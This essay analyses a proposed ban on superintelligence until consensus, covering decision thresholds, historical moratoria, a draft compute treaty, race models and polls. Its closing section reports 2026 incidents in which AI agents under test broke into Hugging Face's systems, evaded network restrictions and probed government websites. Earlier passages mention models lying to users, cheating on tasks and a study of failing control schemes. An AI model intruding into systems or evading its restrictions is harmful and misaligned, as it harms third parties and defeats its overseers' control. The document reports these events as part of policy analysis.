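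These results hold only if the experts judge independently, which real experts seldom do. Suppose that half the time all twenty rely on one study and vote as a bloc, which is then as likely to be right as a single judge. An unsafe technology then passes 16% of the time under the majority rule and 15% of the time with a threshold of 18. The higher threshold gives almost no extra protection, yet it cuts a safe technology's chance of passing from 90% to 50%. Researchers who trained in the same few laboratories and rely on the same tests of AI systems could easily agree for the same bad reason.

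If three of the twenty panel members will vote no whatever the evidence, a safe technology can never reach a threshold of 18, but it still passes by majority 96% of the time. If three will always vote yes, perhaps because they own shares in the company, an unsafe technology passes by majority 10% of the time, but its chance of reaching 18 votes is about one in a million. A strict threshold is therefore better protection against members with something to gain, but a majority rule works better when some members would never agree. A panel on superintelligence might well include both kinds of member.

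### How much certainty is enough

The right threshold depends on how large the harm could be relative to the benefit. Let B be the benefit if the technology is safe, H the harm if it is not, and p the probability that it is safe. Going ahead is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average, which is positive only if p is greater than H/(H + B). If the harm would equal the benefit, the technology must be more than 50% likely to be safe. If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, it must be more than 99% likely to be safe.

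This break-even rule helps show where Ball and Tegmark disagree. Asked how likely an extreme catastrophe was without further regulation, Ball put the chance of AI taking control and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at over 90% if nothing like a drug regulator for AI existed. On Ball's figure, going ahead makes sense unless the harm is at least about 10,000 times the benefit. Someone who thinks human extinction is worse than that could accept his estimate and still want to wait. On Tegmark's figure, building superintelligence would be foolish even if the benefit were several times the harm.

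The same rule can set the number of votes. Suppose a technology is as likely to be safe as not before the twenty independent judges vote. A vote of 11 to 9 in favour should lower the probability that it is safe to 38%, because judges this good would normally give a safe technology more votes. Twelve votes in favour raise the probability to 85%, 13 to 98% and 14 to 99.8%. Fourteen votes are therefore enough even when the harm is 99 times the benefit. A threshold of 18 would make sense only if the harm were more than about 400,000 times the benefit.

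Some people believe that about superintelligence, and on their view a very strict rule is reasonable. But if the judges vote as a block half the time, the technology is only 73% likely to be safe even after a unanimous yes, far short of 99%. A vote of 17 to 3 would then be more reassuring, because the dissent would show that the judges had not voted as a block. Effort would usually be better spent on having separate teams test a system in different ways than on raising the threshold.

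The rule changes when the choice is between acting now and acting later, as it usually is. If waiting would settle whether the technology is safe, but would lose D in benefits if it is, then going ahead at once is better only if p exceeds H/(H + D). If the harm is 99 times the benefit and the delay loses a twentieth of the benefit, the required probability of safety rises from 99% to 99.95%. Delay is therefore very attractive when it loses little and teaches people what they need to know, but it has only drawbacks when it teaches them nothing.

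Tegmark thought little would be lost by waiting. He would accept superintelligence in 20 years instead of three if it were then safe, and he expected "controllable tools" to deliver cures and better productivity in the meantime. Ball thought a ban would also stop many of those tools. He expected that by about 2030 a system would have largely solved mathematics and would reason about law better than any human, without posing the risks that Tegmark feared.

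### Arguments for making change harder than inaction

The economic case for caution about irreversible steps goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974). *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* presents the idea of quasi-option value, which is the value of the information people gain by delaying a commitment they cannot undo. According to the OECD, which publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, it applies when outcomes are uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more.

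*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out the idea in a two-period model, illustrated here with invented numbers. A dam would bring in 10 in the first period. In the second, it would be worth 100 with probability 0.8 or cost 200 with probability 0.2. The expected value of building now is 10 + 80 − 40 = 50. A planner who forgets that she will know more later values waiting at 80 − 40 = 40, so she builds now. But if the uncertainty will be resolved by the second period, she can wait and build only if the news is good, which has an expected value of 80. The quasi-option value is the difference between 80 and 40, and ignoring it leads her to build too soon.

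This does not always make waiting the better choice. If the dam brought in 50 during the first period, building at once would be worth 90 and waiting would still be worth 80. Fisher and Hanemann quote the 1974 paper's caveat that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting but does not rule it out. The argument also justifies a ban only while people are learning something, so it gives no reason to keep waiting for the last parties to agree once the uncertainty has gone.

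Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several well-meaning people, each able to take a step that affects everyone. Each person estimates the step's value with some random error. If they act separately, the step happens as soon as one of them overestimates its value enough, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

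In their illustration, the errors in people's estimates of a step's value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person acting alone wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about half in a group of four and 97% in a group of twenty, even if nobody is reckless or selfish. Several AI companies that each sincerely weighed the risks of superintelligence would be in a similar position, and a binding ban would prevent the most optimistic one from deciding for everybody.

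But Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when any one member can block an initiative. If the step is worth +1 and each of twenty people can block it, somebody will wrongly do so 97% of the time. Their examples include vetoes in the UN Security Council and a Norse myth in which the god Baldr must stay in the underworld because one giantess refuses to weep for him. A rule that allows building only by consensus therefore replaces the risk that one party wrongly goes ahead with the risk that one party wrongly blocks everyone else.

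They recommend deferring to the group, for example by majority vote, which in their model comes close to the best possible result. A majority vote in effect follows the median estimate, which a single wild guess hardly affects. They also cite the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA as a case where scientists agreed to wait for a joint decision. Their argument supports collective judgement but counts against giving each judge a veto.

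Consensus rules leave open who should vote. Counting only those able to act would give too much weight to optimists, because people who thought the project was a bad idea never developed the ability. In the case of superintelligence, the voters would mostly be the companies trying to build it. Including everyone affected would correct that, but it would also bring in billions of people with no particular knowledge of the risks. That may be fair, but it weakens the claim that the vote measures safety.

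Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether following their advice would have been good on balance in the past, because mavericks and whistleblowers have often been right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, builds on that concession. The title claims more than they conceded, since they added that people may remember successful mavericks better than disastrous ones. The historical objection is also weaker for an irreversible catastrophe, because nobody could learn from having trusted the wrong maverick.

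### Arguments against it

In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock compare two costs of making decisions as a group. The external cost is what a person expects to lose when others decide against her wishes. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they show that this cost falls as more people have to agree and reaches zero under unanimity, since she can then block anything that would harm her. The other is the cost of reaching a decision, which depends on the share of the group that must agree. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they conclude that a rational person would always support unanimity if the cost of bargaining were negligible.

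Bargaining, however, takes time and effort. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock note that a group could avoid this by letting one person decide, so dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if nothing else mattered. People therefore have to weigh the effort of bargaining against the harm a bad decision could do. When a mistake could ruin everyone, a lot of bargaining is justified, though probably not an unlimited amount.

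Their reasoning also depends on which choice counts as the group's action. A ban on a new technology harms someone dying of a disease it might cure, and he may never have agreed to the ban. Requiring unanimity to lift the ban would not protect him, while requiring unanimity to keep it would expose everyone else to the technology's risks. Rae argues in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that nobody can wholly escape the authority of others, and that a universal right of consent is logically impossible. Whoever designs the rule has to choose who must live with a result they didn't accept.

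Another objection is that people tend to prefer what they already have. Bostrom and Ord (2006) review the evidence in *The Reversal Test*. In one experiment, students randomly received a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap, but about 90% kept what they had. In another study, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service and 58% of those with unreliable service chose what they already had, while fewer than 6% of either group chose the other's arrangement.

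Bostrom and Ord suggest a test for this bias. Someone who objects to raising a quantity should say whether lowering it would also be bad and, if so, why the present level happens to be best. They applied the test to genetic enhancement of intelligence and concluded that much of the opposition came from bias. A similar question for defenders of a long-standing ban is whether they could win a vote to impose it today. When the whaling commission voted on its moratorium in 2006, it was almost evenly divided, so neither side could have won a three-quarters majority to impose or lift it.

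Defenders of a ban on superintelligence have a fair answer to this test. Tegmark does not claim that today's AI is ideal, and wants companies to keep improving it within limits. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large, and that high potential losses can justify leaving things as they are. But they insist that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo, since a change may also turn out much better than expected. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, which is the break-even rule again.

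The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related objection to the precautionary principle, which in its strongest form requires whoever creates a potential risk to prove that it is acceptable. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that the principle leads "in no direction at all", because doing nothing also creates risks and so the principle forbids that too. A ban on superintelligence might delay medical discoveries or leave development to a country that ignored the ban.

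Sunstein's objection defeats the claim that caution always favours a ban. It is much weaker against someone who compares the risks on both sides and finds one far larger. Supporters of the 2025 statement who fear extinction can make that comparison, and they would do better to rest their case on it than on a general duty of precaution.

### Whether a ban until consensus would ever end

Under a post by thezvi defending the statement, a reader asked whether any technology had ever met its two criteria. The reader wrote that there had always been a moral panic, from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones, so the statement looked like an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. Requiring both criteria makes approval less likely than requiring only one. If a safe system had an independent 80% chance of meeting each, it would meet both only 64% of the time.

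Tegmark accepts that learning from mistakes worked for fire and cars, but argues that it stops working once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is too many. Nobody is allowed to buy a hydrogen bomb and pay compensation afterwards, and his university would not let him start plutonium research on a promise to be careful. So it matters little that there was no consensus about early cars. Tegmark's answer explains why a ban should start but not how it would end, so the worry that it would be permanent remains.

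Earlier conditions have both lasted too long and been dropped too early. The review requirement for IVF research remained after the reviewing board no longer existed, and the whaling moratorium continued after scientists had finished their work on catch limits. Expert groups, however, dropped the consensus condition on heritable genome editing without anyone declaring it met. A ban on superintelligence might therefore last too long, but governments might also quietly stop applying its condition when it became inconvenient.

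Ball's version of the objection is harder to answer. He said researchers would have to build superintelligence, or at least big parts of it, and test it in a constrained setting to find out whether it is safe. A ban would either prevent the research that could convince scientists or reserve it for one officially approved group. He thought such a group might become a monopoly, perhaps a global cartel of governments, which could itself be dangerous.

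Fisher and Hanemann had dealt with the same problem in a different field. They used the term "dependent learning" for cases where only development can supply the information, and accepted that this strengthens the case for some development. An oil company, for example, can find out what lies under the sea only by drilling. But they thought people usually settle questions about environmental damage through separate research, as when biologists study the medicinal properties of plants in a threatened forest. They considered it an empirical question whether the information required development and, if so, how much.

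Both questions are open for superintelligence. Tegmark described a study with three graduate students at MIT, which calculated that a popular scheme for controlling superintelligence would fail 92% of the time in the most optimistic scenario. The group did this without building such a system, so some learning is possible under a ban. But the result depends on the model's assumptions, and a reassuring figure produced in the same way would probably not have persuaded sceptics.

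An exploratory well also provides information at limited risk, because it is small and the company can plug it. If researchers could test parts of a superintelligent system separately, or study weaker systems that fail in similar ways, a ban could permit that work and still forbid building the complete system. If the dangerous properties appeared only in the complete system, no safe equivalent of the exploratory well would exist. Ball's objection would then be correct, but it would also be a strong argument against building the system, since testing it would carry the same risk the test was meant to measure.

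In other replies from supporters that thezvi collected, Simeon wrote that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without creating a centralised power, and that developers can prove safety before they build. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, asked why the kind of ban that Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. That is a good question, but the answer depends on probabilities that the two sides dispute. Simeon seems too confident that developers can prove safety, and thezvi, who is on his side, does not share that confidence.

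In the debate, Tegmark gave a more practical reply, describing an "FDA for AI" modelled on the US regulator of medicines. Companies would have to demonstrate that a system would not, for example, help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the US government. Independent experts with no financial stake would weigh the harms against the benefits. Ball said that this was a licensing regime and no longer a ban, and in his closing remarks he said that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself.

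Ball was right about that. Tegmark's regulator could approve a system while many scientists still objected, and without polling the public. Tegmark again defended the statement's vagueness, saying that it was meant to create political will and that experts would write the law afterwards. If so, the statement's supporters could avoid the "never ends" objection by replacing the consensus condition with a test that a regulator can apply.

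### Remedies

People who want to keep a consensus condition can reduce the risk that it gets stuck, most simply by naming a judge who can declare the condition met. If the judge is a body whose seats a government can leave empty, the law should also say who decides when it cannot, such as a court or a committee of parliament. The question put to the judge matters as much. Ball would oppose a law requiring the nine justices of the US Supreme Court to vote publicly on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not worry much about the result, because he expects that they would nearly always clear the model. He would worry about a panel of union representatives and other stakeholders with a broad brief, which might block a useful system because it threatened jobs.

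Tegmark agreed that signatories supported the statement for very different reasons. Some feared a loss of control, others mass unemployment or an insult to human dignity. All these reasons count under the second condition, public buy-in, and perhaps they should. A separate vote on safety would at least prevent an objection about jobs from being counted as a finding about risk. Parliament or a referendum could then decide the other questions.

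**A stated threshold** can apply to the votes or to the risk. The twenty-judge example suggests that a vote of about 70% would often be strict enough if the judges worked separately. For risk, Tegmark cited nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years before it may build a reactor. A similar number would give developers a target. Ball replied that regulators approve aircraft by checking positive claims about parts, such as the alloy in a turbine, and that nobody knows what the equivalent claims would be for a system that can do almost anything. This is a serious gap at present, and a precise figure based on guesswork might be worse than an honest vote.

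**Review dates** make the judge look at new evidence and help with outdated rules. Ball complained that the FDA's methods suit treatments tested on large populations but fit badly with medicines made for one patient, and that too many people depend on the old system for it to change easily. But a review only obliges people to talk, as the whaling commission has done for decades, so it works better if the judge must end it with a recorded decision.

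**An expiry date** has much more force, because supporters of the ban must then win a vote to keep it, and the veto passes to their opponents. Suppose that a ban on an unsafe technology lapses unless 18 of the 20 judges vote to renew it. If each judge recognises the danger with probability 0.7, the ban lapses 96% of the time. If 11 votes are enough to renew it, the ban lapses about 5% of the time, compared with 1.7% if it stays in force until 11 judges vote to lift it. An expiry date with renewal by simple majority is a tolerable compromise for most technologies. For one that might cause extinction, a 5% chance of release at every renewal is far too high, and the ban should stay in force until a vote lifts it.

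**A duty to give reasons** doesn't directly change votes, but it makes it harder to use a veto for unrelated purposes, as some members of the whaling commission did over the bowhead quota in 2002. If a judge on an AI panel had to publish her reasons for voting no and the evidence that would change her mind, researchers would know what to work on. She could still invent a pretext, but other judges could test it, and a government could require the panel to vote again once researchers had supplied the evidence she asked for.

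## The cases compared with one another and with a ban on superintelligence

Several of the earlier limits would have ended differently if they had named who would decide when to lift them, stated a threshold for lifting them, or set an expiry date. The table compares eight of these limits, counting the influenza researchers' pause of 2012 and the US funding pause of 2014 as separate cases, and He Jiankui's experiment as a breach of the 2015 limit.

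| Limit | Condition for lifting it | Judge | Decision rule | Default | How it ended | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate containment | None named; in practice the Asilomar meeting | None set; a show of hands | Continues | Most work resumed under containment in 1975 | Yes, with no known breach |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Safety, and broad societal consensus on each use | None | None | Continues | Later expert reports dropped the consensus condition | One known breach, in 2018 |
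| Call for a moratorium on heritable editing, 2019 | About five years, then notice, evaluation and national consensus | Each government | None set | No approvals | Governments never adopted it | Untested |
| Bird flu transmission research, 2012 | Time for researchers to explain the work and for governments to review policy | The researchers | Joint letter | Lapses after 60 days, but researchers extended it | Researchers ended it in 2013 where governments had set rules | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
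| US gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A completed review and a new policy | US government | Official decision | Continues | One department lifted it for itself in 2017 | Mostly; critics dispute one project in Wuhan |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Compelling evidence that it poses no extraordinary danger | None | None | Continues | Still in place; newer bans omit the condition | Untested |
| US funding of IVF research, 1975 | Ethical advice on each project | Ethics Advisory Board | Advice only; the secretary decided | No funding | Congress repealed it in 1993 | Yes for federal money; private clinics were exempt |
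| Commercial whaling, 1982 | Scientific assessment, then discussion of new catch limits | Member governments | Three-quarters of votes cast | Continues | Still in force | Partly; three countries still hunt |

Of the eight limits, only the recombinant DNA moratorium and the two pauses on virus research ended because somebody decided that the condition had been met, or nearly met. All three conditions could be met by work that people could finish, such as developing a method of containment or a new policy, and in all three cases the judges either did the research or paid for it. Nobody has ever declared that society as a whole agreed. The IVF rule and the whaling moratorium lasted because they stayed in force unless someone acted, and some of those with the power to act preferred not to. The eight are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they may leave out pauses that ended quietly and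 without dispute.

### Defining the forbidden act and detecting it

A regulator can establish whether a doctor has implanted an edited embryo or a ship has caught a whale, but nobody can examine a half-trained AI model and tell whether the finished one will be superintelligent. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, a chapter on AI and legal personality, Chesterman (2026) doubts that the law can easily define when a machine comes to resemble a human mind.

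In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty that avoids this problem by regulating computing power. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build it. The limits are in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during training. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and training above 10^22 FLOP, which would take 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a week, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

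This rule is clear, but by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the proposed limit, and none of them was superintelligent. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The limit would also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could stay within the limit and build a system that would originally have needed 27 times as much computing power.

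They would therefore also ban research into better training methods, though they admit that such a ban is controversial and normally a bad idea. The biologists of 1974 did not have this problem, because better laboratory methods did not turn a forbidden experiment into a permitted one.

Large training runs should at least be easier to detect than He Jiankui's work was, since they need thousands of specialised chips. The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites that inspectors can visit. If its council orders an inspection of a suspicious site, the host country must open it within 24 hours. People who report violations would have secure channels, a right to asylum and protection from confidentiality agreements, none of which He's confidants had.

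Small projects would be much harder to find. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to machine intelligence without an intelligence agency noticing. Whaling inspectors had a similar difficulty when the Soviet Union concealed part of its catch for years, but an undetected whaler could not endanger other countries.

### The number of capable actors and what they stand to gain

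Few organisations can train the most advanced AI, which makes a ban on superintelligence easier to enforce than one on embryo editing, a procedure that one scientist with a small team carried out in Shenzhen. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers. They also quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing budget for a frontier model. Both numbers reflect the present method of building AI and would grow if the cost of training fell.

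A ban that covered only the leading countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Nobody expected large profits or a military advantage from mirror bacteria, and whale meat lost most of its market. AI companies do expect large profits, and governments see AI as a contest for power. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the response of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, to the 2025 statement. The institute pointed to Alibaba, a Chinese company whose chief executive had already announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and concluded that a unilateral moratorium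 would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

This objection is serious against an American ban but weaker against a joint one. The recombinant DNA case is still discouraging, because biologists kept to the 1974 moratorium when commercial rewards were distant, but some became careless about the NIH rules once they were racing to clone insulin. AI companies would face similar pressure from the first day of a ban.

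### Evidence of safety and permitted substitutes

Under the 1974 moratorium, researchers could test weakened bacteria without making the molecules they feared, and in 2015 the summit organisers let laboratories keep editing embryos that nobody would implant. Under a ban on superintelligence, researchers could also study the failures of weaker systems. Scher and colleagues list some familiar ones, including users tricking models into ignoring their safeguards and models lying to users or cheating on tasks. The draft treaty would let its technical body authorise training for safety evaluations, even above the normal limit.

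But Scher and colleagues also argue that the hardest problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, years of good results with weaker systems would not settle the main question, just as studies of single molecules do not settle it for mirror life. The lack of a judge would then matter more, because somebody would have to decide how far to trust indirect evidence.

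Substitutes made some of the earlier limits much easier to accept. Doctors could treat patients with somatic editing, couples could test their IVF embryos, and chemists could make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Hardin's announcement of the 2025 statement offers a comparable substitute in controllable AI tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education. The draft treaty would leave existing models in use and exempt technologies such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

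Narrow AI tools, such as better medical scanners, would preserve many of the benefits that patients and businesses want, but they would not satisfy companies that hope to automate most intellectual work. Narrow tools also use much of the same hardware and some of the same methods, so their makers would keep skills and equipment that could help somebody break the ban. Somatic editing overlaps with embryo editing in a similar way, but there the forbidden use requires an extra step, starting a pregnancy.

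### What one defector could cause

One scientist, He Jiankui, broke the limit on heritable editing, and Norway objected to the whaling moratorium, but neither act defeated the purpose of either limit everywhere. So it is reasonable to say that the limit on heritable editing largely held.

Scher and colleagues reject this standard for superintelligence. They note that most people credit the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states low, even though India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and North Korea left. For superintelligence, they argue, a single failure anywhere could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. The treaty they propose would therefore let countries sabotage or bomb a project as a last resort, whether or not the country hosting it had signed.

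Enhanced viruses and mirror bacteria are the closest precedents, because either could spread from one laboratory across the world. The restraint on mirror life is untested, and the pauses on virus research stopped only work that a government funded or that a few dozen researchers had agreed to postpone. If supporters of a ban on superintelligence are right about the danger, the ban would have to prevent every breach for decades, and none of the eight cases shows that people can do this.

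A state that believed this and also distrusted its rivals might bomb a data centre on poor intelligence. The draft treaty requires evidence, proportionate force and a later review by its council, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself if it had ordered the attack. The biological limits carried no comparable risk, since nobody proposed to enforce them by war.

### How writers on AI have used the precedents

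The Future of Life Institute borrowed the Asilomar name. In January 2017 it invited researchers, executives and academics to the same Californian conference centre, where they agreed on 23 voluntary principles for developing AI but did not stop any work. The institute called for a six-month pause six years later, whereas the scientists of 1974 and 1975 paused first and then met to write rules.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the institute copied the weakest part of the original meeting, which gave outsiders no chance to set the agenda. They argue that the AI meeting was worse in one respect, because many of those who wrote its principles had a financial interest in AI. They also accuse the institute of drawing attention away from present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, towards speculative ones in the distant future.

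Paul Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists from publicly funded institutions should agree with the public on regulation early, because once company scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Several organisers of the 1975 conference had reached a similar view by 2000, when they met with ethicists, lawyers and officials to reconsider it. The group agreed that the conference model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had become too polarised for consensus and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Both conditions also apply to AI today.

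Blue and Hogan's criticism fits the 2017 principles better than the 2025 statement, which asks for a prohibition instead of voluntary good conduct and would lift it only with public support. Their worry that superintelligence draws attention away from discrimination is harder to assess, since people can campaign against both, and Blue and Hogan offer little evidence that one campaign has weakened the other.

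Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* is more favorable to the precedent. It argues that the 1975 meeting showed that oversight and innovation can coexist, but notes that most recombinant DNA researchers then worked in universities, while most AI developers work for private companies that guard their methods. It calls for strong public regulation and "speed bumps", and does not present a complete pause as the only solution.

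Chesterman uses different precedents. He doubts that prohibition alone can stop a technology from spreading, since work may move underground or abroad, but he cites human cloning and biological and chemical weapons as areas where states have set limits with some success. Scher and colleagues also rely mainly on arms control, including a protocol that bans lasers designed to blind soldiers.

Weapons bans are better models for inspection and enforcement than anything in the history of gene editing. But they have no clause that ends them once scientists agree that the weapon is safe, and campaigners against cloning rarely ask for such a clause. The bans support the claim that states can prohibit a dangerous technology, but they don't show how to lift a prohibition.

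### What could replace the consensus clause

Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty to show what the 2025 statement might look like in practice, but the treaty would have unlimited duration and its articles contain no consensus clause. The accompanying paper suggests conditions that leaders might set for lifting the restrictions, such as a research field that has been solving problems of alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) for years, an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong protection against misuse, and a single AI project under global supervision. Leaders might also require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power.

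The decision would rest with an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, which could change the treaty only by consensus. Other treaty members could propose amendments, attend a review conference every three years and take part in some debates, but they would have no vote. Scientists would advise, and the public would have no formal role.

Letting two governments decide together when to lift the ban settles who judges and by what rule, which the statement leaves open, but it gives up the requirement of broad agreement. Deadlock is less likely when two parties must agree than when dozens must, as in the whaling commission. But two leaders who wanted to restart the race could do so against the advice of most scientists, and either could keep the ban in place for reasons unrelated to safety.

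The rule also has a weakness that the whaling commission's does not. Better training methods would gradually make the computing limits too loose, so the council would have to keep lowering them. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower them at once, but the lower limits would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved them. A government that wanted weaker restrictions could therefore get them by withholding approval. Most rules that favour the status quo keep a ban equally strict when no one acts, but under this one the ban would weaken.

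A country could leave the ban on twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain a legitimate target if it resumed the banned work. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission and rejoined on better terms, and this provision would make it much harder for a country to do the same.

Roussel and colleagues ask whether states would join a moratorium without trusting one another's motives. Their paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for or with the Future of Life Institute. In the model, two states choose once, at the same time, between racing and pausing. Racing is faster but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both if the racer wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes the risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's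 advantage. Each state loses C in a catastrophe.

A mutual pause is stable, meaning that neither state gains by breaking it alone, when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1.

Here P is the leading state's chance of winning when both behave alike, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome of the race is. The state that is behind has more to gain from breaking the pause, so the condition is the one under which that state would keep it. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), σ is 0.1 and the states are evenly matched (P = 0.5), the pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

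At that point a mutual race is also stable, since neither state wants to be the only one to pause. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, because the result depends on diplomacy. Each state prefers to pause whatever the other does only when a catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad. If one state has a large enough lead to win 90% of the time, it prefers to pause once a catastrophe is about as bad as victory is good, but its rival keeps racing until a catastrophe is about 3.7 times as bad as victory is good.

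A government that seriously feared human extinction would put the harm far above any of these figures, so the model supports the claim that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests. This result depends partly on the assumption that if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk and no loss from the delay. The model therefore leaves out the chance that a pause never ends or ends too soon, and includes no one who must decide when to lift it. It also ties the speed gained by racing to the risk taken, so it cannot represent a government that thinks it can race quickly and safely.

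Roussel and colleagues say that leaders act on the risk they perceive, and argue that perceived risk is rising. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and government initiatives from 2023 and 2024. They acknowledge that more competitors would probably make a moratorium less stable, and that a party facing an election may prefer a short-term gain to the country's long-term interest.

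### What the polls measure

The figures most often quoted in support of a ban come from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to Hardin's summary, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the existing "unregulated development". If the sample was representative, the sampling error on the 64% is about two points either way.

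The wording is a bigger problem than the sample size, because the institute's accounts of the survey sometimes describe the condition as proof of safety and sometimes as scientific agreement. The 5% support for unregulated development also doesn't establish Tegmark's claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", since some of the others might accept a regulated race and some may have had no opinion.

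A majority of respondents also expected somebody to build superhuman AI anyway, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) analysis of the survey. Some who wanted to wait may therefore have doubted that waiting was possible, which could weaken their support once a ban required sacrifices.

Independent polls show widespread unease about AI but don't measure support for a ban. Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll to corroborate the 64%, but that poll dates from May 2023, more than two years before the statement. It found that 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). People can believe that and still oppose a ban, for instance because they fear another country would build the technology first. A newer Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 53% worried AI would cost somebody in their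 household a job, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

Answers also depend on how alarming the question is. YouGov (2026) surveyed Americans for *The Economist* between 29 May and 1 June, and only 22% agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built a superintelligence. Most supporters of waiting may therefore fear something more ordinary than extinction, such as unemployment. Evidence that scientists can control superintelligence would do little to calm such fears.

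*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully and moving fast to stay ahead of countries such as China. Eight in ten chose careful development and two in ten chose speed. Voters agreed much less on who should regulate AI.

These polls are good evidence that many Americans want AI companies to slow down, but they cannot show whether there would be "strong public buy-in" for building superintelligence later. Someone who wants to wait for scientific agreement may still object to building it once scientists agree. An exercise like the British citizens' jury on embryo editing, which set safety aside, would come closer to testing public buy-in, though it would have to take place in many countries.

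### The AI companies' own pauses in 2026

AI companies did not stop when the Future of Life Institute asked them to in 2023, but two of them halted some work in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused one type of training for its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned run of that training on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

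OpenAI paused more of its work in September. The Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI's promise to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, and attributed the decision to an agent that had evaded network restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

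In these pauses, both companies stopped some profitable work while rivals carried on, which weakens the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. The pauses are still poor precedents for a ban that lasts until there is consensus. OpenAI's condition for resuming concerned evidence rather than consensus, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had been met, just as Fouchier, Kawaoka and their colleagues decided for themselves when to end their bird flu pause. Each company was also responding to its own incidents, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to stop companies before an incident, when their own systems had given them no obvious reason to stop.

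Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, too, a leader far ahead can pause without fear of being overtaken, while companies or states that are nearly level have that fear.

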